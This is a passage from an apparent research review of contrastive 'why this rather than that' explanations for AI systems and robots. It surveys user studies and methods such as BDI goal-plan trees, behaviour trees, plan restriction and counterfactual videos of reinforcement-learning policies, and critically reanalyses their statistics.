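A program can try to predict the foil instead of waiting for the listener to state it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried this with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggests pilates. The conventional explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, goals and liking for indoor group activities. The contrastive one is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

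To find the foil, the researchers trained a model on exercises chosen by laypeople. For a character $x$, a second step compares the AI's suggestion, $y_{\text{fact}}$, with the likely human choice, $y_{\text{foil}}$:

$$\Delta = w \circ g(x, y_{\text{fact}}) - w \circ g(x, y_{\text{foil}})$$

The function $g$ scores how well an exercise suits the character in each respect, and $w$ contains the weights learned from an expert's choices. The symbol $\circ$ means item-by-item multiplication. Positive results are advantages of the suggestion, and negative results are advantages of the foil. The explanation leaves out results of zero, and a language model turns the remaining differences into sentences.

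People answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, and then five more alone. The table shows their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Suggestion with conventional explanation | 39% | 58% |
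| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a predicted choice than from the conventional explanation. The difference was eight percentage points, less than half a question out of five, and the researchers measured it immediately after the task. Still, this result is the best evidence here that contrast can teach people something they can use without the AI.

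Contrast did not help people resist bad advice, but the experiment was a weak test of whether it could. Whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the researchers made the foil wrong too, so even a careful comparison of the two would not have led people to the right exercise. Buçinca and colleagues mention earlier fact-checking research in which people relied less on wrong answers after reading the case for and against each claim, so a better foil might have helped.

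The explanations of the wrong suggestions were apparently also unfaithful. When the simulated AI made a mistake, it suggested what the model of laypeople would choose, but the program took its reasons from the expert's weights. A contrastive explanation can make a mistaken choice look sensible if that choice has some advantage over the foil.

### Working out who broke the rules

Contrastive explanations also did well in an experiment on self-driving cars. In *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) showed pictures of 24 traffic scenes to 101 people in Britain, with captions supposedly written by the car. The researchers made the cars drive on the right and invented some road signs so that everyone had something to learn. Depending on their group, people read why the car had acted, why it had not done something else, what would happen if it did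 something, or only what it was doing.

They then answered 30 questions about scenes without captions. The "why not" group averaged 20.2 correct answers, compared with 17.8 for "why", 16.1 for "what" and 15.5 for "what if". The "why not" group was significantly better than every other group at predicting the car's next action and at identifying who had broken the rules. But the "why" group did best at choosing the statement that described a scene.

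These results are weaker evidence for contrast than they seem, because the captions also differed in content. In near-misses and collisions, the "why not" template required the caption to state the relevant road rule emphatically. In collisions, the caption also had to explain why the car was in the right and why it had not reacted in time. This information gave readers a clear advantage in deciding who was at fault, whether or not the caption mentioned an alternative. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues conclude in *Towards Accountability* that the type of explanation matters most in emergencies and collisions. The extra content may be part of the reason, at least in collisions.

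People's ratings of the explanations did not match their scores. On a five-point scale, the "why" group rated its explanations 3.83 on average, and the "why not" group rated its own 3.34. No type of explanation significantly changed trust in self-driving cars. *Why Not Explain?*, by Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues, likewise reports that explanations with causes improved understanding without directly improving trust.

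### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers chose the foil, what they measured and which groups they compared.

| Experiment | Foil | Measure | Comparison without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Alikhani | An alternative written by the researchers | Rankings | None |
| Cau and Spano | The opposite loan decision | Decisions and ratings | No AI, and AI alone |
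| Röber and colleagues | A different price, not the person's own estimate | Estimates, predictions and reliance | AI alone |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Predicted, random or the person's own | Later decisions without help | No AI |
| Omeiza | An action the car did not take | Quiz and ratings | None, but one group got no reasons |

The obvious foil for a refused loan is approval, because the applicant wanted the loan, but a house price has no obvious foil because one person may have expected a slightly higher price and another a much lower one. The theory therefore predicts that contrast will help more reliably with loans, and the results loosely fit this prediction. Point counterfactuals did not significantly improve house-price estimates, but this is weak evidence against the theory because nobody checked whether the counterfactuals addressed the price people had expected.

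Buçinca and colleagues tested the choice of foil directly. People learned more when the program predicted the foil than when it chose one at random, as the theory implies, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). People did no better when the program used their own choice as the foil, which should have been the ideal contrast. They scored 43 percent, compared with 47 percent for the predicted foil, and the difference was not significant. Two things may have lowered their score. People who had already chosen the same exercise as the AI got a conventional explanation instead of a contrastive one, and those who committed to a choice first felt less competent, perhaps because the AI seemed to be correcting them. Even so, the theory gives no reason to expect a guess at someone's foil to work as well as the real one.

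The choice of measure can reverse the result within a single experiment. People found the counterfactuals for loans harder to understand than the charts but may have made better decisions with the counterfactuals. In the driving experiment, the "why" captions got higher ratings, but the "why not" captions led to higher quiz scores. In the exercise study, how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned. Contrast can also do better on ratings than on objective tests. Röber and colleagues reviewed earlier research on point counterfactuals and found consistently favourable opinions but mixed results for objective understanding.

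The rankings by Ahn and Alikhani therefore count against the first prediction, that people will generally like contrastive explanations and find them easy to understand, but they don't measure whether people learn more from such explanations, which is the second prediction.

Without a group that receives no explanation, researchers can compare explanations with each other but can't tell whether any of them helps. The complete explanation could rank first even if all six were useless. An explanation can also be better than none without being better than the alternatives, as with the interval counterfactuals. The exercise study did have a group without explanations, but that group received no AI suggestions either, so researchers can't separate the benefit of a conventional explanation from that of the suggestion it came with.

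None of these experiments cleanly separated contrast from selection. The contrastive explanations of exercises were also more selective than the conventional ones, and the "why not" captions sometimes contained more information than the "why" captions. The explanations with a random foil provide a partial check, since they were also selective but led to scores only two points higher than conventional explanations did. To test contrast and selection separately with the delivery robot, researchers would have to ask porters which route they expected, then give each porter either one cause or all the causes, with or without a comparison to that route. Another group would receive no explanation, and everyone would then predict the robot's route on another evening.

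## Answering from the robot's goals and beliefs

Such an experiment would need a robot that can give both a full answer and a contrastive one about the same decision. A robot can do this if its program contains explicit goals and beliefs. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, a common design for such programs, a belief is a stored statement about the world, such as "the fire door is locked". A desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the program has committed to. The names come from human psychology, but here they refer to data the program can look up.

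### Reasons in the terms people use for each other

Bertram Malle, who studies how people explain behaviour, distinguishes three kinds of reason. A desire is what someone wanted to achieve, a belief is what they took to be true, and a "valuing" is a like or dislike. A porter carrying the parcel might say they wanted to get it upstairs, thought the short corridor was locked, and would rather walk than wait for the lift. Miller reports De Graaf and Malle's argument that people will expect machines to explain themselves in the same terms.

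There is some evidence for this. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,300 explanations of driving in 14 scenarios. People judged explanations that cited a purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones, whether a person or a computer was driving.

Long before this, researchers had built BDI programs that could explain their own actions. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2020) describes a program by Harbers and colleagues that logged its past goals, beliefs and actions, then picked a few of the goals and beliefs to explain an action. Trainees could use these explanations to discover that they had misjudged what a simulated character knew or wanted.

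Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, added preferences to serve as valuings. They asked 109 people to rank five explanations of how a visiting academic had got coffee. The two highest-ranked explanations both included a preference. One compared the coffee with the alternatives, for example by saying it was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. The other, which two of the three groups preferred, called it the best coffee available and added a belief, such as "I had no money". Explanations in Harbers's style, which gave a goal and a belief, ranked lower.

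In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) found the same pattern with a phone assistant that unexpectedly bought its owner a bus ticket. Including a preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a goal. The favourite explanation combined preferences with beliefs and was longer than some of the others, so Winikoff and Sidorenko advised against limiting answers to a single reason. Both studies measured people's opinions of the explanations and did not test what people could do with them.

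In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025), 33 people rated explanations of a kitchen robot's surprising actions and found the robot's overall goal of little use on its own. For example, someone asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, and it drives to the dishwasher without picking any up because the door is closed. On a five-point scale of usefulness, explanations that cited the key circumstances averaged 4.38, a longer account of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88, and the goal alone averaged 1.59.

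This seems to conflict with the driving study, but the listeners knew different things. The person in the kitchen had given the robot its goal, while someone watching a car change lanes usually doesn't know where it is going. A goal is probably worth mentioning only if the listener can't already guess it.

### Collecting a full answer from a goal-plan tree

A program needs a rule for finding the relevant goals, beliefs and preferences. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) takes them from a goal-plan tree, a diagram of all the ways a robot can pursue its goals. The ends of the branches are actions, each with preconditions and effects. Every other point is a goal. Some goals require all the steps below them, in a fixed order or any order, while others require the robot to choose one of several options. Each option can have a condition that must hold before the robot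 can choose it.

The tree for getting coffee looks like this:

- Get coffee (choose one option)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one option)
      - Fetch your own card, if you have one
      - Get a colleague's card, if the colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (in order)
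    - Go to the office, take a coffee pod, make coffee
  - Get shop coffee, if you have money (in order)
    - Go to the shop, pay, collect the coffee

Suppose the robot fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available and the robot had money, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you fetch your own card?" To give a full answer, the program collects three kinds of reason.

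It finds desires by listing the goals above the action in the tree. It skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".

For beliefs, the method collects the preconditions of the action and of earlier actions, except those the robot brought about itself. It also includes the conditions of the options the robot chose on the way down the tree, and the failed conditions of options the robot could not take.

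Finally, it looks for available options that the robot did not choose, and reports that the robot preferred the one it took.

The rules differ slightly for two kinds of choice. If the robot tries options in a fixed order, the answer mentions only the failures of earlier options. If the options exclude each other, the answer doesn't mention the failed conditions, because the chosen option's condition already implies that the others failed.

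### The foil as a filter

The full answer to the question about the card contains six reasons. Winikoff uses the foil to filter this list. If the question is "Why did you fetch your own card instead of getting a colleague's?", only two reasons remain.

| Reason in the full answer | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | No | Either card would have served this goal |
| A staff card was available | No | This made the kitchen possible with either card |
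| Ann was not in her office | No | This affected the earlier choice of where to get coffee |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | This also affected the earlier choice |
| I had my own card | Yes | It is a precondition of the action in question |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Yes | It decided between the two cards |

The program drops every goal that the action and the foil share, along with that goal's conditions. It keeps the reasons that are relevant to the point where the two paths diverge, and those further along the path the robot took.

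It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with Grice's rules of conversation, since someone who asks about an action presumably found everything before it unsurprising. This is reasonable if the listener watched from the start. But a porter who meets the delivery robot halfway down the long corridor may ask about its current action because it is the only one they have seen, even though the surprising decision came earlier.

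The filter is looser than Lipton's difference condition, which requires that a reason have no counterpart on the foil's side. The robot's own card and a colleague's card were both available, so only the preference meets Lipton's condition.

How much the filter removes depends on where the two paths separate in the tree. If someone asks why the robot fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the paths separate at the top, so Winikoff's rules keep all six reasons in the answer, including Ann's absence, which is irrelevant to the choice between the kitchen and the shop.

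This matters when the listener doesn't state the foil. Winikoff's program then considers every valid foil and combines the answers:

$$\mathcal{E}_{X/?} = \bigcup_{f \in vf(X)} \mathcal{E}_{X/f}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{X/f}$ is the set of reasons for doing $X$ instead of $f$, and $vf(X)$ is the set of valid foils. A foil is valid if the robot did not do it but, at some choice above $X$ in the tree, could have taken a different option that begins with it. The program therefore drops a reason only if every valid foil would remove it. This ensures that it never leaves out a reason required by the foil the listener has in mind, but the explanation may be no shorter. For example, going to the shop is a valid foil for fetching the card, so the program again gives all six reasons in answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?"

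### Answers that stay short

To measure how much a stated foil shortens answers, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and at most five levels. Their shape was based on an earlier tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, the program compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

A filter can only remove reasons, so no contrastive answer could be longer than the full one. More interestingly, once full answers contained more than ten reasons, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length however long the full answer became. Contrastive answers were also much shorter for two example trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics application.

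The test used one stated foil at a time, so it doesn't show how long the combined answers are when the foil is unstated. The random trees also used arbitrary conditions, so the test can count reasons but can't show whether the remaining reasons would help anyone.

### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff then tested the answers on people recruited online. Of 161 respondents, 30 failed at least one attention check. Another 27 rated their trust in the systems inconsistently, which left 104 for analysis, about 35 in each of three groups. One group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations and one saw none.

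All participants read about three actions by a robot making pancakes and three by a search-and-rescue drone. In one scenario, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation is that the robot wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and has no mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it has no mixer.

People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who saw full ones. On a five-point scale, their median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 compared with 3.0, and in the drone 3.67 compared with 3.17. But they did not rate the explanations as better, and were no more likely to say the level of detail was about right.

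At the end, all participants saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred. They favoured the contrastive explanation in two pancake scenarios, and the full one in the third pancake scenario and the first drone scenario. They had no significant preference in the other two.

Neither contrastive nor full explanations significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. Median trust without explanations was 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone, slightly lower than with contrastive explanations and higher than with full ones. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were also less likely than those who saw none to believe that the system had done what it should. Contrastive explanations may therefore have done better than full ones mostly because the full ones did harm. Winikoff suggests that the full explanations were too long or complicated.

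### Which results survive correction

The study ran many statistical tests, so some of its significant results could be due to chance. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value in a group of tests by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The table's corrections are made separately for each question, with two tests for trust (one per system) and six for each of the other questions (one per scenario).

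| Result | Reported p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive raised trust in the pancake robot, compared with full | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Contrastive raised trust in the drone, compared with full | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Contrastive raised belief that the robot acted correctly, scenario 1 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| The same, scenario 2 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| Contrastive raised perceived understanding, scenario 2 | 0.041 | 0.24 |
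| Full lowered belief that the system acted correctly, compared with none, scenario 3 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| The same, scenario 4 | 0.012 | 0.063 |
| Preferences in scenarios 1 to 4 | 0.004 or less | 0.011 or less |

The split in preferences is the firmest result. The differences in trust also remain significant after correcting for the number of scenarios, though narrowly for the drone. The finding that full explanations can be worse than none does not remain significant, because Winikoff had corrected it only for the number of groups compared. A stricter correction would cover all 14 comparisons of contrastive and full explanations on trust, understanding and correctness together. The smallest p-value would then rise to 0.075, and none of those differences would be significant.

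The exclusions are another reason for caution. Of the people who had passed the attention checks, Winikoff removed a fifth because of their answers about trust, one of the main outcomes. They gave those answers after seeing the explanations, so removing these people could have changed the difference between the groups.

Even if the increase in trust is real, the study can't show whether that trust was calibrated. Both systems acted sensibly in all six scenarios, so more trust was the right response. A faulty robot with equally short explanations might have gained just as much trust.

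The explanations may also have affected trust for reasons unrelated to contrast. In two drone scenarios, someone asks the drone to deliver supplies, but the full explanation gives its task as guiding a responder. An attentive reader had good reason to trust that drone less. None of the explanations included a preference, although Winikoff's earlier studies had found that people valued preferences more than any other part of an explanation.

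### When the program picks the wrong foil

In the third pancake scenario, the robot turns a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was tossing the pancake in the air, which the text didn't mention. Winikoff suggests that few people would have expected the robot to toss it. They were probably wondering why it turned the pancake at that moment. The first side was ready, but the filter had removed that reason. People preferred the full explanation, which included it.

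The same problem may explain their preference in the first drone scenario. The drone has agreed to guide a responder but flies towards a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive explanation says that the drone flew towards the station instead of charging because it was not at the station. Most people would surely want to know why the drone wasn't guiding the responder, but this explanation leaves out the low battery.

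Only two of the six contrastive explanations stated their foil, so people had to guess the comparison in the other four scenarios. In those four, the study was closer to testing short explanations against long ones than to testing contrast. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves, which would avoid answers about a comparison they didn't have in mind.

### Finding the moment when the foil became impossible

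Even with the right foil, "the fire door was locked" doesn't tell the porter when or how the robot came to believe this. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, describe a program that looks up this information in the robot's log. It identifies the plan the robot followed, $\pi_R$, and looks for plans that contain the foil. If there are several, it picks the one whose preconditions are most similar to those of the real plan. It then lists the preconditions that only this foil plan, $\pi_F$, has:

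$$\Delta = \mathrm{Pre}(\pi_F) \setminus \mathrm{Pre}(\pi_R)$$

For each of these, the program searches backwards through the log for the last event that made it false. In one example, a household robot orders beer instead of taking one from the fridge. The missing precondition is that the fridge contains beer, and the log shows when the robot deleted that belief. The delivery robot could use the same method to find the update that marked the fire door as locked, which would help the porter trace the mistake.

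Davies and Esfandiari tried the program on three small scenarios and did not test it with users. They also point out that it can't explain every choice. If both plans were possible, no precondition was missing, so the log has to record why the robot chose one over the other.

This limitation also reveals a weakness in Winikoff's method. Its rules report a preference whenever the robot passed over an available option, but the robot may have just taken the first option on its list. "I preferred my own card" would then be a plausible explanation of a choice that involved no preference. For such statements to be faithful, the tree must include the actual basis for the choice. The version in *Why Bad Coffee?* does this by labelling each option with its quality, cost and distance.

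### Explaining behaviour trees

Many robots use a behaviour tree instead of explicit goals and beliefs. The program regularly sends a signal, called a tick, from the top of the tree down through its branches. The branches end in conditions to check and actions to carry out. Each condition or action returns success or failure, and an action can also return that it is still running. A "sequence" continues to its next branch only if the previous one succeeded, and a "fallback" continues only if the previous one failed. The delivery robot might have a fallback that tries the short corridor first, then the long one if that fails.

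Older explanation programs for behaviour trees could answer "Why are you doing this?" by naming a step higher up in the tree. But according to *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025), only those based on language models could explain why the robot had done one thing and not another. Love and colleagues turn the behaviour tree into a causal model, which records how each branch affects the next and how the robot's surroundings affect both. To answer "Why A and not B?", their program changes one variable at a time and recalculates the outcome. If the change leads to B, the variable's real value is a reason for A. If no single change leads to B, the program tries two at once, and so on.

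In one of their examples, a caregiver asks why a robot that runs memory exercises ended one instead of repeating the sequence of symbols. The program finds that the user's estimated frustration was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if it had been 0.7 or lower. The caregiver can then ask why the frustration was so high, and the program can trace the causes back through earlier ticks.

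To test the method, Love and colleagues ran a behaviour tree twice, changing one variable between runs, then found the first difference in behaviour and asked the program to explain it. The program passed if the changed variable was among its reasons. In 1,800 comparisons on random trees, the change affected behaviour 687 times, and the program found the cause every time. It also succeeded in all 196 such cases in a simulation of the memory exercise, taking about half a second on average.

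The perfect score mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because the program tries every possible single change to a model built from the robot's own rules, and each case had one such change to find. On a real robot, the causal model could be incomplete. The method also assumes that the same situation always produces the same result.

Love and colleagues gave the same information to two language models, phi4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models named the changed variable in only 6 to 53 percent of cases. Both are small by 2026 standards, so these results are weak evidence of what the best current models could do. Half of the tests also limited the models to one reason, while the search program could list as many as it found.

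In the memory exercise, the program found almost ten explanations per question on average, and as many as 37. Each correctly answers the contrastive question, but a caregiver would not want to hear them all. The program has no rule for choosing among them, and Love and colleagues leave that problem and tests with users to future work.

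## Answering by working out the rejected alternative

A robot can also answer "why not that?" by planning the alternative and comparing it with the plan it carried out. It can then tell the porter how much later it would have finished if it had gone through reception. Filtering the reasons in a goal-plan tree is enough to explain that a locked door ruled out the short corridor, but not to work out this delay.

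### Turning the question into a constraint

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, built a program that does this in six steps:

1. The program takes the planning model, the robot's plan and the person's question.
2. It turns the foil into a constraint and adds this to a copy of the model.
3. The robot's usual planner solves the restricted problem.
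4. A separate program checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model.
5. The person sees both plans side by side, with their costs, and with added, removed and rescheduled actions in different colours.
6. The person stops, or asks another question about the original model or a restricted one.

The listener supplies the foil, so this method, unlike model reconciliation, needs no estimate of what the listener believes. But the listener and the planner must use the same names for actions and objects.

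To find out which constraints they needed, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 151 fell into seven types.

| Question | Times asked | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan? | 75 | A is forbidden |
| Why do A at this point rather than B? | 35 | B replaces A, and the planner works out the rest |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | The plan must include A |
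| Why do A before B rather than after? | 10 | The order is reversed |
| Why do A outside this time window? | 6 | A is allowed only inside the window |
| Why do A now rather than earlier or later? | 6 | A must happen earlier or later by a stated amount |
| Why not do A in this time window? | 2 | A must happen in the window, but can also happen at other times |

Krarup and colleagues conclude that about 90 percent of the questions were contrastive. That figure depends on reading "Why did you do A?" as "Why did you do A rather than not do it?" People named the action they had expected instead in only 35 questions.

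The program adds the constraints to the model as ordinary facts and goals, so any planner that can read the model can use them. To force an action into the plan, the program adds a fact that only this action can make true, and requires the fact to be true at the end. To forbid an action, it adds a fact that is true at the start and that the action would make false, and requires the fact to be true at the end.

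### A delivery with two jobs

Suppose that at ten past six the delivery robot has to take a parcel from the loading bay to an office and collect the post from reception. The long corridor to the office takes 4 minutes. A shorter corridor would take 2 minutes, but the map lists its fire door as locked. Reception is 5 minutes from the loading bay and 3 minutes from the office. Handing over the parcel and collecting the post take a minute each.

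The robot goes to the office first and finishes in 4 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 9 minutes. The porter might ask any of these questions:

| Porter's question | Constraint | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you deliver the parcel before collecting the post? | Collect the post first | Reception, then office: 5 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 10 minutes |
| Why did you take the long corridor? | Long corridor forbidden | The same 10-minute plan |
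| Why didn't you take the short corridor? | Short corridor required | None |

The robot can answer the first two questions by saying that the alternative would take a minute longer. For the third, the planner finds no plan, and Krarup and colleagues' program doesn't explain why. The porter can only go back to an earlier plan or try another constraint.

They mention earlier research by Göbelbecker and colleagues that could fill this gap by looking for changes that would make an impossible task solvable. In the example, changing the map entry to "unlocked" produces a plan that takes 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7 minutes. The robot could then say that the short corridor would save two minutes, but its map lists the fire door as locked. This is more useful than either fact alone, because the porter learns which map entry to correct and how much time the correction would save.

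A planner that runs out of time hasn't shown that the foil is impossible. Krarup and colleagues tested 840 restricted problems with a limit of three minutes, or six for the slowest problem, and the planner found no plan for 86 of them. They could not tell whether these 86 had solutions. In such cases, a robot should report only that it found no plan. When the planner succeeded, the constraint usually made little difference to planning time. The median increase was under four seconds for every original problem.

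### What the comparison leaves unexplained

Some of the restricted problems led to better plans than the original problems did. This can happen because planners often return a plan that works without proving it is the best, and an added constraint can lead the search to a better one. In such cases, the correct answer to "why not that?" is that the robot should have chosen the alternative.

This also limits what the method can show about faithfulness. The comparison shows how the foil would have performed according to the robot's model, but the planner may never have evaluated the foil. "It would have taken a minute longer" can be true without being the reason the robot did something else.

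The new plan may also be a poor version of what the person had in mind. In Krarup and colleagues' main example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves in about 20 minutes. If someone asks why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the planner sends Tom to prepare it and then continues as before, which takes 23 minutes. When the researchers required the added action to contribute to a goal, the planner had Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, and the plan grew to 29 minutes. Someone who had thought of a sensible use for shelf 4 would learn little from either comparison.

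Even a good comparison can leave the person to work out why an action was needed. About halfway through the original plan, Tom drives away from a shelf for no obvious reason. Forbidding this move makes the plan about three and a half minutes longer, because Tom would block the shelf that Jerry needs to reach. The display shows the extra time and the changed actions, but not that Tom would be in the way.

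Krarup and colleagues tested the display on 20 people. Ten saw the two plans with costs and differences highlighted, and ten saw them without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported p-value is about one in ten million, which suggests that the analysis treated every answer as independent, although the answers came from only 20 people. Both groups saw the alternative plan, so the study tested the effect of highlighting, not of contrast, and it didn't measure whether anyone understood the plan better. Some participants wanted to know the logic behind an action, and one asked for an explanation in sentence form.

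### Explaining a team's plan in words

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) produces such sentences for teams of robots. A team's plan has three connected parts: which robot does each task (the allocation), when each task happens (the schedule), and how each robot gets to its tasks (the motion plan). If someone asks why the dump truck isn't clearing a pile of debris, the program changes the allocation so that the truck does, and has the planner work out a new schedule and new motion plans.

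The program then checks whether this foil is possible. A robot might lack the necessary equipment, the tasks might be in an impossible order, or there might be no clear path. If the foil works, the program compares the total time, the time for each task and the time each robot spends working. It puts differences above 10 percent, and every change in who does what, into sentence templates. Schneider and colleagues chose the 10 percent threshold by simulating many foils at different settings, so another kind of task may need a different one.

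In one example, the explanation says that the person's alternative would take 32 percent more time, 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55. The real increase is 39 percent. The program apparently divided the difference by the average of the two times:

$$\frac{63.4 - 45.55}{(63.4 + 45.55)/2} \approx 0.33 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{63.4 - 45.55}{45.55} \approx 0.39$$

The error grows with the size of the difference. In the same explanation, one task would take 154 percent more time, which by this formula means almost eight times as long. The sentence is fluent and the comparison behind it may be sound, but a listener who trusts the percentage will underestimate the difference.

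The explanation is still useful because it also gives the ambulance's speed as 40 metres per second and the dump truck's as 4. The ambulance's correct speed is 8, so an attentive reader could spot the mistake.

Schneider and colleagues planted mistakes like this one in a study where 22 people checked plans for a simulated emergency. Four robots (a dump truck, two fire engines and an ambulance) had seven tasks, such as clearing debris and rescuing people. Each person saw six scenarios. Two were correct, and the other four each had five errors in the robots' equipment, their speeds or the task requirements. People who suspected an error could propose other allocations, read the explanations and correct the specification.

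Half of the participants used CE-MRS. The others used an earlier contrastive method, which showed a table of the tasks that would take more or less time. If a foil was impossible, the earlier method reported only that the foil contained an error and could not run.

| | CE-MRS | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Average number of unnecessary changes | 1.33 | 5.24 |
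| Correct judgement of the original plan | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Correct judgement of the final specification | 18.2% | 22.7% |

Both groups received contrastive explanations, so this large improvement came from a difference in content and isn't evidence that contrast helps. CE-MRS listed what each robot could do and what the task required, where most of the errors were, and significantly improved people's corrections of both. The two groups corrected speeds about equally well. The study had no group that received the same lists without a comparison, so a plain table of equipment and requirements might have helped almost as much.

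More worryingly, most participants who had finished making corrections could not tell whether the specification was right, whichever method they had used. At least one error remained in 75 percent of the scenarios with CE-MRS and in all of those with the earlier method. Someone who always said that errors remained would have been right far more often than the participants were.

This is probably partly because the program calculates each comparison from the same specification the person is trying to check. A strange result can reveal an error, such as an ambulance moving at 40 metres per second, but an ordinary result doesn't show that the other entries are correct. If the porter asks the delivery robot about one corridor and gets a sensible answer, the rest of the map could still be out of date. Schneider and colleagues point out that neither method was designed to assess whether the whole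 plan was right.

### Showing what a learned policy would have done

A policy learned by trial and reward has no list of preconditions that a program could add a constraint to. But with a simulator, researchers can make the policy take a different action and watch what follows. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this with cars on a simulated motorway. Its program, COViz, saves the situation, forces the car to take its second-best action once, and then lets the policy drive for several more steps. It then restores the saved situation and does the same with the policy's preferred action. A video shows the two cars moving apart.

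COViz can do this at every moment of a drive, so it has to choose which moments to show. It ranks each situation $s_i$ by how different the two outcomes are after $k$ steps:

$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \bigl|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\bigr|$$

Here $s^p$ is the situation that follows the real action, $s^q$ is the one that follows the forced action, and $V$ is the policy's own estimate of future reward.

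Amitai and colleagues trained three cars to give different priorities to changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. People watched four situations for each car and judged which of two goals had the higher priority. One group saw the comparison videos, another saw a reward decomposition with a bar for each goal, and a third saw both.

| Explanation | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
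|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips of the car | 31% | – |
| Comparison video | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Video and bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining the video and the bars worked significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. The video showed what would happen, and the bars showed how much value the car assigned to it. Amitai and colleagues write that each explanation alone also did better than guessing. This is hard to reconcile with their sample question, which has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

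People's preferences were the opposite of these results. In the second study, everyone tried all three explanations, and 57 percent ranked the video alone first, while 53 percent ranked the combination last. One person found the combination too confusing. In the first study, the group that saw only ordinary clips had the lowest scores but the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

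*ACTER* (2024) found a similar mismatch with a different method, which generates alternative sequences of actions to help people diagnose a policy's failures. People preferred these explanations to simpler ones but were no better at diagnosing or correcting failures with them.

### When nobody knows what would have happened

COViz uses the policy's second choice as the foil, which may not be the alternative the listener has in mind. Amitai and colleagues say users could choose the action instead. A harder problem is that one different action often changes very little. When they first selected situations by how strongly the policy preferred one action over another, the car usually steered back at once, so the two videos were almost identical. They suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions. A porter who asks about the short corridor wants to know what would have happened if the robot had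 driven down it, not if it had turned towards it for a second and then turned back.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that COViz is also limited to policies that choose from a fixed list of actions. That suits a simulated car that can speed up, slow down or change lanes, but many robots choose a speed or an angle from a continuous range. The paper proposes a method for such cases. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of learned policies only in simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

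In simple environments, a program can return to an exact moment and try again. A robot in a real corridor can't do this, and its policy may estimate how good an action is without predicting what will happen next. The forced action may also lead to a situation that was rare in training, where the policy's next moves and reward estimates are less reliable, so the robot's explanation would compare its choice with a guess about the alternative.

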